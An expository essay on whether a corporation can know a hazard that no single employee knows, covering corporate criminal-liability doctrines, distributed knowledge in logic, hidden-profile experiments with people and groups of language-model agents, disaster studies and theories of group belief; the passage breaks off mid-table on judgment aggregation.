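# Whether a corporation can know a hazard that no single employee knows

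## What it means for a firm's knowledge to be split among its employees

Corporate knowledge, a topic in law and philosophy, is what a company knows, as distinct from what its directors, staff or shareholders know. The law treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and commit crimes, and many legal rules depend on what a person knew when acting. Since a company has no brain, courts need a rule for deciding which facts count as known to it. Any such rule runs into difficulty when all the relevant facts were somewhere inside the company but no single employee knew them all.

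Suppose a firm makes industrial coatings. Employee A, who buys the ingredients, knows that one product contains a certain additive. B, in sales, knows that customers heat this product above 80 °C. C, a chemist, knows that the additive gives off a toxic gas above 80 °C. The three have never had a reason to share what they know. Together, their facts entail that customers who use the product in the usual way will release a toxic gas, but nobody at the firm believes that the product is dangerous. Any two of the facts would not be enough to show that it is. A and C, for example, could work out that the coating would be harmful if someone heated it, but not that anyone does.

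If a customer dies and a newspaper reports that "the company knew", the phrase could describe different situations. In one, C had seen the purchasing records and the sales reports and realized what they meant, but never got the warning to the board. Somebody knew, and the dispute is over whether a chemist's knowledge is the firm's. In another, nobody had ever tested what the additive does when hot, so the firm had no facts to combine, and the complaint is that someone should have looked. The original example lies between these. A, B and C together had all the facts needed to see the danger, but no one combined them. Facts held in this way are dispersed knowledge. General Motors' faulty ignition switch is the familiar real case of information scattered across a large company.

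Actual disasters usually combine these situations. The same firm may have an ignored chemist in one department, scattered reports in three others and a test that nobody ran. Distinguishing the situations is still useful, because an argument that works for one often fails for another. "Someone there knew" is a good answer to a board that pleads ignorance of what its chemist had found, but not when A, B and C each held only one fact.

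### Information, belief and knowledge

Here, information means any fact that an employee holds or a company file records, whether or not anyone has drawn a conclusion from it. To believe something is to take it to be true. Knowledge is harder to define. Most philosophers start with a true belief that the believer has good reason to hold, then argue over what else knowledge requires.

The legal scholar Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, uses an example to distinguish information from knowledge. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to say whether the total reaches five dollars, but doesn't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Diamantis argues that corporate law has never dealt adequately with this distinction, so its doctrines either treat none of a firm's scattered information as knowledge or risk treating all of it as knowledge.

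At the coatings firm, A, B and C each know their own fact in the full philosophical sense, since they have true beliefs and good grounds for them. But no one at the firm believes the conclusion. Criminal law requires less for knowledge than philosophers do. On Diamantis's reading, it requires true belief but not good reasons, so a person who trusted a horoscope and happened to be right could count as having known. This lower standard does not help a prosecutor of the coatings firm, because it still requires belief.

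### The guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a mental state, called mens rea, as well as an act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, sorts mens rea into four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The levels are easiest to see in one person, such as a plant manager who alone decides whether the coating ships.

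The manager acts with purpose if the aim of shipping it, or the "conscious object" in the Code's phrase, is to poison customers. A manager who does not want to hurt anyone, but who has put the three facts together and ships because the order is large, acts with knowledge. The Code defines knowledge differently for circumstances and for results. For a circumstance, such as the presence of the additive, the person must be aware that it exists, or be aware that it is highly probable and not actually believe the opposite. For a result, such as an injury, the person must be aware that it is practically certain to follow.

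Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager is reckless if he has heard that the additive is harmful when hot, suspects that some customers use ovens, and ships it without asking. He can be negligent without suspecting anything, if he has never thought about heat but a reasonable person in his position would have. The Code requires a gross departure from proper conduct for both recklessness and negligence, so an ordinary slip does not qualify.

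Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. When a statute defines a crime without naming a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Ignorance of a fact is a defense whenever it rules out the mental state the crime requires.

When the facts are divided among A, B and C instead of held by a single manager, none of the three wants to hurt anyone or knows that the product will. None of them is reckless either, because recklessness requires consciously disregarding a risk, and none of them is aware of it. That leaves negligence, which under the Code is enough only where the law defining the offense provides for it. Even then, it is hard to attribute negligence to any one of them, because they may each have done their own job with care. The firm holds the same facts that would have made the single manager a knowing wrongdoer, but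 dividing them among three people has reduced the culpability from knowledge, near the top of the scale, to negligence, at the bottom, or to none.

The doctrine of willful blindness, which allows courts to treat a person as knowing a fact that the person took care not to confirm, does not close the gap. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances*, a patent case, the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A plant manager who strongly suspects the fumes and cancels the test that would settle the matter meets both requirements. A, B and C meet neither because they suspect nothing and therefore have nothing to avoid.

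Executives who design a firm so that facts stay apart are a more troubling case. Diamantis discusses a gas pipeline that explodes because its operator ignored minimum safety standards. Back-office staff knew the standards, field workers knew how the company ran the pipeline, and the two groups did not talk. The reason might be innocent, such as a technical fault that no one could have noticed. Executives might have seen the need for a communication channel between the groups but thought it too expensive. Or an executive worried about criminal liability might have shut down an existing channel. Diamantis regards this last possibility as morally equivalent to knowledge, but doubts that willful blindness covers it, because that doctrine concerns a person's own ignorance and the executive was keeping others ignorant. This doubt seems right if the executive had only a general worry about what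 employees might piece together. An executive who suspected this particular violation, and shut down the channel to avoid hearing of it, would come much closer to the ordinary doctrine.

### Two ways to give a company a mind

For centuries lawyers doubted that a company could commit a crime, because it had no body to act with and no mind to form an intention. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis 2016) describes how American courts came to hold companies criminally liable anyway. Around the time of the Civil War, they began to make companies pay for harm that employees did on the job, under a civil law rule called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). They then extended the rule to crimes, first to failures to act, then to acts that required no guilty mind, and in the early twentieth century to crimes that did require one.

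The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per hundred pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its general traffic manager and assistant traffic manager agreed by letter to give one Detroit dealer a rate of 18 cents so that he would not ship his sugar by water. The dealer's side paid the full rate and later collected a rebate, which federal law prohibited. The trial court fined the assistant manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

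The railroad objected that fining the company punished its innocent stockholders, who had authorized no crime. The Court rejected this objection. The statute already made an agent's act the carrier's own, but the Court held more broadly that companies can act only through their agents, and that where a crime consists in purposely doing what a statute forbids, the law may charge companies with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents". Otherwise, it reasoned, many offenses would go unpunished because corporations largely ran the economy.

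Federal courts now attribute an employee's act and state of mind to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Both conditions are easy to meet. An employee can be acting within the scope of the job even while disobeying explicit instructions. In one case that Diamantis recounts, a lobbyist defrauded his own employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. The court upheld the charges against the employer because the lobbyist might also have meant, in some confused way, to serve its interests.

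English law took a narrower approach. Under the identification doctrine, a crime that requires a guilty mind is the company's own only if the guilty person is senior enough to count as the company. The standard authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A poster in a Tesco shop window offered large packs of washing powder at a shilling off. The evening before a customer complained, an assistant found that the reduced packs were gone, filled the shelf with full-price ones and failed to tell the manager. The manager did not check the shelf and wrote in his daily record that all special offers were in order. The customer, a pensioner, asked for the advertised price but had to pay the full one.

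The offense required no guilty mind, but Tesco had a defense if the fault lay with "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable care. The judges therefore had to decide whether the manager's carelessness was Tesco's, and they held that it was not. Lord Reid explained that some people act as the company itself, and he said of such a person that "his mind is the mind of the company". This small group includes the board, the managing director, perhaps other superior officers, and anyone to whom the board has given part of its functions with full discretion. The manager ran one shop among several hundred and had three layers of supervisors between him and the board, so he was not part of this group.

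After the decision, one member immediately protested in Parliament that nobody had imagined a large concern could escape liability by blaming one of its managers (Hansard, 1971). The minister saw no need to act, and later courts kept the test strict. According to *Corporate Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, even a director does not automatically count as the company's mind for every purpose, as a 2018 case against Barclays confirmed.

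Parliament has since widened the class. From December 2023, a company was guilty of a listed economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within their authority. A senior manager here is someone with a significant role in running the whole organization or a substantial part of it. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that on 29 June 2026 a new statute extended this rule to every offense.

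The American and English rules give different results for the chemist who worked out the danger and whose warning never reached the board. Under respondeat superior, the American rule, the coatings firm knows what the chemist knows, provided the matter falls within the chemist's job. Under the English identification doctrine, the firm does not know, and the 2026 reform would not change that unless the chemist also ran a substantial part of the business. The two rules agree about A, B and C, however, because each treats one person's mental state as the company's. English law now applies to the mental states of more people than it did, and American law to those of all employees, but neither combines what different people know. If no single person has the required knowledge, the company does not have it under either rule.

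Companies can exploit this gap. Diamantis argues that respondeat superior rewards a company for leaving compliance information scattered, since the more any one employee knows, the easier the company is to convict. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, makes the same point about managers who place staff in sealed units so that no one has full knowledge of an illegal act. Knowledge can also be split unintentionally, because large firms divide labor for efficiency, and top executives often know the least about daily operations. Some American courts have responded with the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds employees' knowledge together.

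### What turns on the answer

Whether a firm knew can determine whether it committed a crime. American law makes knowledge an element of false claims against the government, money laundering and several kinds of fraud. The pipeline company in Diamantis's example would have committed a federal crime if it knowingly violated the safety standards. If it did not know, it may not have committed a crime under that statute, even if the explosion and deaths were the same.

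In a civil suit, the family of a customer whom the coating killed can usually recover compensation without proving that anyone knew of the gas, because carelessness or a defective product is enough. American courts generally reserve punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, for something like malice or the conscious disregard of other people's safety. If three employees each knew only one harmless-looking fact, a jury may find no conscious disregard.

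Suppose the firm also gave its customers a safety leaflet that describes the coating as harmless in normal use. Deceit requires that the speaker know a statement is false or not care whether it is true, and American securities law requires a similar state of mind, called scienter, before investors can recover for fraud. The employee who wrote the leaflet had asked around and believed it. If only that employee's mind counts, the leaflet was an honest mistake. But if the firm also knew what A, B and C knew, it told its customers something that its own information showed to be false.

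## How separate pieces of information add up to a hazard, and why firms fail to add them

In the 1980s, computer scientists developed an exact way to say that A, B and C together had all the facts needed to see the danger, because networks raise a similar problem. Each machine has only its own memory and the messages it has received, yet engineers want to know what the machines could work out together. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defined what logicians now call distributed knowledge, and the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1995) made the definition standard. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if a person who knew everything its members know would also know that statement, even if no such person exists.

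### Ruling out situations

The formal definition of distributed knowledge starts from the situations each person cannot rule out. Each person has a list of situations that might be the real one, as far as that person can tell, and knows a statement if it is true in every situation on the list. A group can rule out a situation if at least one member can, so the group's list contains only the situations that appear on every member's list. The group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in all of those. For three people with lists R_A, R_B and R_C, the group has distributed knowledge of p when p is true throughout R_A ∩ R_B ∩ R_C.

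The coatings example turns on three yes-or-no questions, which give eight possible situations. Customers are in danger only if all three answers are yes.

| Situation | Additive in the product? | Customers heat it above 80 °C? | Additive toxic above 80 °C? | Customers in danger? | Who can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | nobody |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | C |
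| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | B |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | B, C |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | A |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no | A, C |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | A, B |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | A, B, C |

A, the buyer, knows that the additive is in the product, which leaves situations 1 to 4. Customers are safe in three of them. If A talks to C, the chemist, they can also rule out situations 2 and 4, but not situation 3, in which nobody heats the coating. A and B together would be left with situations 1 and 2, and B and C with 1 and 5. Each pair would therefore still have one safe situation it could not rule out. Only situation 1 is consistent with what all three employees know, so they have distributed knowledge that customers are in danger. All three are needed, because only C can rule out situation 2, only B can rule out situation 3, and only A can rule out situation 5.

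Distributed knowledge is the weakest kind of group knowledge that Halpern and Moses describe. The next level requires that someone in the group knows the statement, and the one after that requires that everyone does. The strongest is common knowledge, where everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Respondeat superior, the American rule, requires the second level, that some employee knows. Halpern and Moses call the move from distributed knowledge to somebody's actual knowledge "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock, in which the computers in a network are all waiting for one another. Each machine records only its own wait, so the network has distributed knowledge of the deadlock until a program collects the records and finds the circle. At the coatings firm, nobody had the job of collecting what employees knew and putting it together.

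### What the definition leaves out

Under this definition a group has distributed knowledge of every logical consequence of what its members know, however long the reasoning would take. The same goes for individuals, so anyone who knows the rules of chess would already know whether White can force a win. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that under their definition a processor can know something without being aware of it or having done any computation to get it, and they say that some purposes call for a definition that takes computing power into account.

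Suppose that C, at the coatings firm, had never seen the additive give off gas, and knew only its molecular structure and some general chemistry, from which it would take a year of calculation to predict the gas. A, B and C would still have distributed knowledge of the danger in the formal sense, but it would be harsh to blame the firm for missing it. Distributed knowledge is better understood as an upper bound on what the firm could have worked out from what its employees knew. If the danger doesn't follow from everything they knew, the firm needed a test that nobody ran. If it does follow, someone may or may not have been expected to draw the conclusion, and Diamantis would settle that by looking at the effort required and at how obvious the conclusion would have been to similar companies.

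Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to quantify the effort a firm needs to establish a fact. Each of the firm's methods gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to (1 − e) / (1 + t/τ), where e is the method's error rate, t is the time or other resources it takes, and τ is a reference amount that depends on the context. The firm's score for the fact is that of its best method, and the firm counts as knowing the fact if this score passes a threshold set by the stakes. With a reference time of one day, an archive search that takes thirty days and is wrong 10% of the time scores about 0.03, while an equally reliable database query that takes seconds scores almost 0.9. The formula fits the sensible view that a board has less excuse for not knowing what a quick search would have found.

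The scores can also be odd. A method that is certain to be right but takes thirty days gets 0.03, while a coin toss gets about 0.5. And the score measures only how easily a firm could answer a question that somebody has already thought to ask. At the coatings firm, three short conversations would have produced the answer, but nobody had a reason to have them.

When a group has distributed knowledge of something, its members cannot always discover it by telling one another what they know. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer show this in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, where the assumption that members always can is called the "principle of full communication". Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, gives a simple case with two people and four situations, w, x, y and z. A statement p is true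 in w and z and false in x and y, and the real situation is w. Ann cannot tell w from x, and Ben cannot tell w from y. The only situation they both consider possible is w, so they have distributed knowledge of p.

But x and y are alike in every respect that Ann and Ben can put into words. In both, p is false and neither person knows whether p is true. Ann has ruled out y, but everything she knows and can state would also be true in y, so her statements don't help Ben rule it out. For the same reason, Ben has ruled out x but can't help Ann do so. Neither will learn that p is true, however long they talk.

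Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, suggest that the two might still succeed by pointing at the situations they consider impossible, or by merging their databases. Two machine operators who each know a fault by feel but can't describe it might be in a similar position. The problem should be rare in most offices, however. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the principle holds whenever the number of situations is finite and the language has enough sentences to tell them all apart. The coatings example meets both conditions, so A, B and C could discover the danger just by talking.

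Logicians have responded to the counterexamples in different ways. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, keep the standard definition and say that it is a misconception to equate distributed knowledge with whatever a group could learn by communicating. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) instead defines distributed knowledge as what the members come to know once they have shared everything, which makes the principle true by definition. Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve definitions, which differ on, for example, whether people speak in turn and whether one member or every member must end up knowing.

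They also point out that talking can change the facts. One employee at the coatings firm might know that the coating is dangerous, while a colleague knows that the safety officer doesn't know of any danger. Together they have distributed knowledge that the coating is dangerous and that the officer doesn't know it. Once they tell the officer, the second part is no longer true. Distributed knowledge therefore concerns how things stood before anyone spoke. That suits a court, which wants to know what the situation was when the firm acted.

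Finally, the logic works only if what each employee believes is true. If a fourth employee wrongly believes that customers never heat the coating, her list and B's have no situation in common, which leaves nothing to draw a conclusion from. Real firms have plenty of mistaken employees. They also have many who only suspect something, and a calculation with probabilities is more useful for them.

### Adding up weak signs

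Suppose that 1% of products like this one have a serious hazard. Four teams each find a sign of it, such as an odd test result or a cluster of complaints, that is five times as likely if the hazard is real than if it isn't. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and each sign multiplies the odds by five. A team that has seen only its own sign should put the odds at 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%. Two signs together give 25 to 99, or about 20%, and three give about 56%. All four give 625 to 99, or about 86%.

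No team alone has reason to think the hazard likely. If each sends its estimate to a manager, the manager gets four reports that the risk is just under 5%, and may well find all four reassuring. Averaging the estimates gives 4.8% again, and adding them gives 19%. To reach 86%, the manager has to work out how far each team's sign moved its estimate from the original 1%, and then combine those changes.

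The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that once someone knows whether the hazard is real, learning that one team saw a sign doesn't change the probability that another team did. If all four teams are reacting to the same customer complaint, forwarded around the company by email, there is only one sign, and the pooled probability stays at 4.8%. A manager who counted it as four would greatly overestimate the probability of a hazard. Anyone who pools evidence therefore needs to know where each piece came from, and summaries often leave that out.

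Even at 86%, there is about a one in seven chance that the product is harmless. Many philosophers would deny that this is knowledge, since they deny that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets knows that it will lose. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a manager who has seen the pooled figure might know of the hazard without knowing that it will cause injuries. Knowledge of a result requires awareness that it is practically certain, and 86% falls short of that. But the presence of the hazard is a circumstance, and awareness of a high probability can be enough for knowledge of a circumstance. A court might consider 86% high.

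Recklessness is easier to establish. A manager who has seen the 86% figure and ships anyway has consciously disregarded an obviously substantial risk. But before anyone pools the evidence, no one is aware of more than a 4.8% risk. If the hazard is a deadly gas and a cheap test would settle the matter, even a 4.8% risk could be substantial and unjustifiable. A team that ignored its own sign might then be reckless, though about a much smaller risk than the company's combined evidence supported.

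### Why groups leave facts apart

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used a task called a hidden profile to test whether people pool what they know when they meet. In this task, the facts that everybody has point to one option, and the facts that members hold separately point to a better one. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students at Miami University in Ohio chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had a profile of sixteen facts. Candidate A was the best, with eight facts in his favor, while B and C had four each. All three had four facts against them.

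In some groups of four, every member received all the facts. In the others, each member read all four points against A but only two of the eight in his favor. Each had a different pair, so together they had all eight. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Fewer than a quarter of the students in the split groups had preferred A before they met, and discussion did not correct this. In one version, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. In another, Stasser and Titus gave half of each group a reason to prefer B and the other half a reason to prefer C. They expected the disagreement to bring out the facts about A, but it didn't. All seven split groups that chose A happened to start with at least two members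 who favored him.

Stasser and Titus attribute this to sampling. People mention only some of what they know, so a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If, for example, each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time. People are also more likely to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much to remember.

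A meeting at the coatings firm could easily go the same way. Everyone knows the product sells well and has passed its standard tests. Only B knows the fact about ovens, and B has no reason to think it worth mentioning.

Later experiments have confirmed the pattern. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. They also mentioned far more of their common information than of their unique information, a difference of about two standard deviations. The quality of a decision seems to depend on whether the unique facts come out at all. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching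 award, and only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

These results don't transfer directly to a company. The participants in the Stasser and Titus experiment were students with little at stake, and the "best" candidate was only the one with more points in his favor. A toxic gas hazard is a matter of fact, and a group that gets hold of the right three facts can check the conclusion. But the students also had advantages that A, B and C lacked. They were all in one room with a single question and a short list of facts, and they had been told that their information might differ.

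### Groups of language models

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, which might share facts more thoroughly than people do. To test this, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people during a flood. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, while the other two destinations, West City and East Town, look well prepared. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know the facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town. The right answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

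Li and colleagues tested 15 AI models and found that groups of agents who each held only part of the information got 30.1% of the answers right after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. People also struggled with three of the tasks, though less than GPT-4.1, the one model compared with them. Human groups improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people with full information scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 groups improved from about 1% to 23%, while the model scored 73% with full information.

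Some models did much better than others. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%, and its agents noted when another agent's point was new to them and asked for missing facts. Weaker groups agreed early on the wrong answer. How well a model reasoned individually did not reliably predict how well it did in a group. Versions of GPT-5 did very well with full information, but in groups they did hardly better than some smaller models.

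Li and colleagues then looked for the point at which the groups went wrong. On 18 of the tasks they tried several ways of running the discussion, with these results for two of the models:

| How the discussion ran | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
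| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the agents had all the facts, they nearly always drew the right conclusion, so their failures came from not sharing what they knew. The summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less, presumably because a summary, like the minutes of a meeting, can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned.

Simpler remedies improved accuracy less. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy to 47%, and telling them that their information differed raised it to 37%. Accuracy peaked at fifteen rounds of discussion and fell at twenty. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. For most group sizes, however, this comparison includes only a handful of tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

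GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the 65 tasks and was used to test whether each was suitable, which may have made the benchmark unusually hard for that model. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share more information. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Consilience* (2026) argues that adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better group reasoning, and *BASIS* (2026) uses the same 65 tasks to test an instruction asking each agent to consider what the others may know or lack.

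### Warnings inside real organizations

The experiments probably understate how hard it is to pool information in a large organization. A group with eleven facts can disclose them all at the start, but a company has millions, most of which have nothing to do with any hazard, and its employees are rarely all in the same conversation. The best evidence on this difficulty comes from sociologists who have studied disasters.

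Barry Turner, a British sociologist, examined the reports of three public inquiries into disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), and developed the argument in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that the disasters had long "incubation periods", when events accumulated that conflicted with the accepted view of the danger, but no one noticed or understood them. The people involved had different information, so they formed different pictures of the same situation.

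One of Turner's cases closely resembles the coatings example. In 1968 an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a level crossing at Hixon, in Staffordshire, and eleven people died. The crossing was a new automatic type that gave road users 24 seconds' warning of a train. The transporter was so long and slow that it needed about a minute to cross. The railway knew how much warning the crossing gave, and the haulage company knew how its vehicle moved, but the danger was apparent only when the two facts were combined.

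In another of the cases, a heap of coal waste slid down a hillside at Aberfan, in Wales, in 1966 and buried a school, killing 144 people, most of them children. Local people had already seen the danger, and the council had written to the National Coal Board about it. Turner treats this as a failure to take outsiders' complaints seriously. Aberfan is closer to the coatings firm's chemist, whose warning nobody acted on, than to A, B and C. Pooling more facts would not have helped unless someone in authority had listened.

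The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the disaster partly by "structural secrecy," the way an organization's structure keeps people from knowing things even when nobody is hiding them. Specialists see only their own part of the work and have trouble judging anyone else's. Before each flight, engineers' findings went up through several levels of review, and each level received less detail than the one below. Vaughan rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule.

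The warnings about the seals were also spread out over time. Engineers had found damage on some earlier flights but not others, and each time they examined it and found a reason to consider it acceptable. This resembles the four teams with a 4.8% estimate each, except that here the signs reached many of the same people, one at a time. Each sign was weak enough to explain away, and explaining one away made it easier to dismiss the next. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold during a hurried conference call among three sites, but they could not convince the managers that the data supported their argument.

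Vaughan's account makes it harder to infer guilt from the fact that information stayed apart, because an organization that never had a channel between departments may leave the same scattered files as one where an executive shut the channel down. An organization that never had such a channel may still be to blame, since managers can know that specialization keeps information apart and plan for it. But they would be to blame for how they organized the work, not for having known about the seals.

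Both sociologists worked backward from disasters, which makes scattered warnings look more telling than they were. After a school is buried or a shuttle is lost, investigators know which facts to look for among thousands. No one holds a public inquiry into companies that had equally worrying information but no disaster. The warning time at Hixon and the speed of the transporter stand out now because they explain a collision, but before it they were two of the many figures that a railway and a haulage company used every day.

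## Whether a group can believe what its members do not

No employee of the coatings firm believed the product was dangerous. If knowing something requires believing it, as most philosophers hold, the firm could have known of the danger only by having a belief that none of its staff shared. People often attribute beliefs to organizations, as when they say a ministry thinks inflation will fall, but philosophers disagree about what such sentences mean.

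### Counting the members' beliefs

The simplest view of group belief is the summative account, on which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton defended this view in a 1975 lecture, *Social Objects*. His example was the industrial working class, which is determined to resist anti-union laws if all or most industrial workers are. He thought that any further talk of a group's mind was metaphor. Gilbert and Pilchman acknowledge in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* that the account is attractive because it requires only the beliefs of individual people.

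Quinton seems right about opinion polls. When someone reports that teenagers like Facebook, the teenagers need not have done anything together. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls this an aggregate attitude, an observer's summary of what individuals think. He distinguishes it from a corporate attitude, which guides what an organization does. A company can act on its board's view of a matter that most of its staff have never heard of.

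Critics of the summative account first argue that shared belief is not enough for a group to believe something. Suppose every member of a philosophy department privately thinks eating meat is wrong but keeps quiet for fear of how colleagues would react. Few people would say that the department believes eating meat is wrong. A defender of the account could add that the members must also know that most of them agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a counterexample to this version, similar to one from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A company has a dress code committee and a telephone committee with the same members, who all think spandex is unsuitable for the office and know that they agree. The telephone committee still has no view about spandex, though the dress code committee might well have one.

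Other examples are meant to show that a group can believe something that no member does. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who rejects this conclusion, describes one in *Group belief*, an essay for Oxford University Press. A department has one graduate place left, and its members agree that Jane Smith is the best remaining applicant. None of them actually believes this. Each thinks she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department then recruits her and defends her to the administration as the best candidate. Because the department speaks and acts as if she is the best, many philosophers conclude that it believes she is.

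These examples have persuaded most specialists, but they rely on intuitions about ordinary speech. A summativist could reject those intuitions, for example by saying that the department had an official position on Jane Smith but no belief about her.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert proposed the best-known non-summative account in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) and has developed it since. On the current version, people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body".

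Someone who decides to go to the store has a personal commitment to go, and can end it by changing their mind. To make a joint commitment, several people must each openly express readiness to commit all of them together. They can do this in words, with a nod or, in many settings, by staying silent when someone makes a proposal. Once everyone has done so, they are all bound, and normally none of them can end the commitment without the others' agreement.

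Members who believe something as a body must together speak and act as a single believer would. If the coatings firm's safety committee agrees that the product is safe, a member speaking for the committee must not flatly deny it, though she can say she personally has doubts. If the committee had agreed that the coating was dangerous when hot, its members would have to avoid approving instructions that told customers to put it in an oven. They owe this to one another, so any of them can rebuke a colleague who does not comply. Gilbert regards this right to rebuke as evidence for her account, since people who merely happen to share an opinion have no such complaint against one who denies it.

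These steps don't require any member to believe what the group believes. One member might agree in order to end a long meeting, and another to please the chair. The committee could therefore believe that the coating is safe while every member privately doubts it.

This is harder to apply to a whole company, since a worker on the production line has expressed no readiness to believe anything about additives. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela deals with this by distinguishing operative members, whose positions give them the authority to settle the group's view, from everyone else. In a company, the operative members might be the directors. They jointly accept a view as the company's, and other employees ought to go along with it at work. Gilbert similarly allows that people can jointly commit themselves to believing whatever their leader says on a subject, so they may not know what they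 are committed to believing.

### Belief or acceptance

Several philosophers agree with Gilbert about what happens in such a committee but deny that it is belief. They call it acceptance, which means adopting a claim as a premise for some purpose. A defense lawyer may believe that a client is guilty and still not accept it when preparing the closing argument. On this view, people can choose what to accept, but their beliefs respond to evidence and they cannot change them at will.

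Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that a group adopts a view as a means to its goals, so the view is acceptance rather than belief. He adds that anyone who mistakes it for belief will see groups change their "beliefs" for irrelevant reasons and conclude that the groups are irrational. The safety committee fits his description if its members called the coating safe because a recall would have been expensive.

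Gilbert and Pilchman reply that nobody can accept a claim on another's behalf without authority, so a group accepts only what the group itself has chosen to accept. They imagine six strangers in a train compartment. One says that it is stuffy, and the others agree. On Gilbert's theory, this exchange makes the six a group. Because the group did not exist beforehand, it cannot have chosen its view, so the view does not count as acceptance.

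This is ingenious, but it depends on Gilbert's theory of what makes a group and on a sharp distinction between a choice by the group and a choice by six people together. Gilbert and Pilchman's better argument is that philosophers developed the concepts of belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, so a group's state might not fit either one exactly. Deborah Tollefsen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, similarly suggests that our inability to believe at will may be a limitation of human beings and not part of what belief is. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, would change Gilbert's wording so that the members commit themselves to a claim "as true" and not to doing something as a body.

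Much of this dispute is about what to call a belief, since both sides agree on what the committee members said and what they owe one another. The choice matters more when a company cites its belief as an excuse. If calling the coating safe were enough to make the firm believe it, directors who wanted to avoid a recall could call it safe and later claim that the firm had made an honest mistake.

### Three directors and a vote

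The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on how groups combine their members' judgments. Suppose the coatings firm's three directors have to decide whether the product is dangerous. They agree that it is dangerous if and only if three claims are all true. Each director doubts a different claim.

| | Additive in the product? | Customers heat it above 80 °C? | Additive toxic above 80 °C? | Product dangerous? |
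|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Director 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (3–0) |

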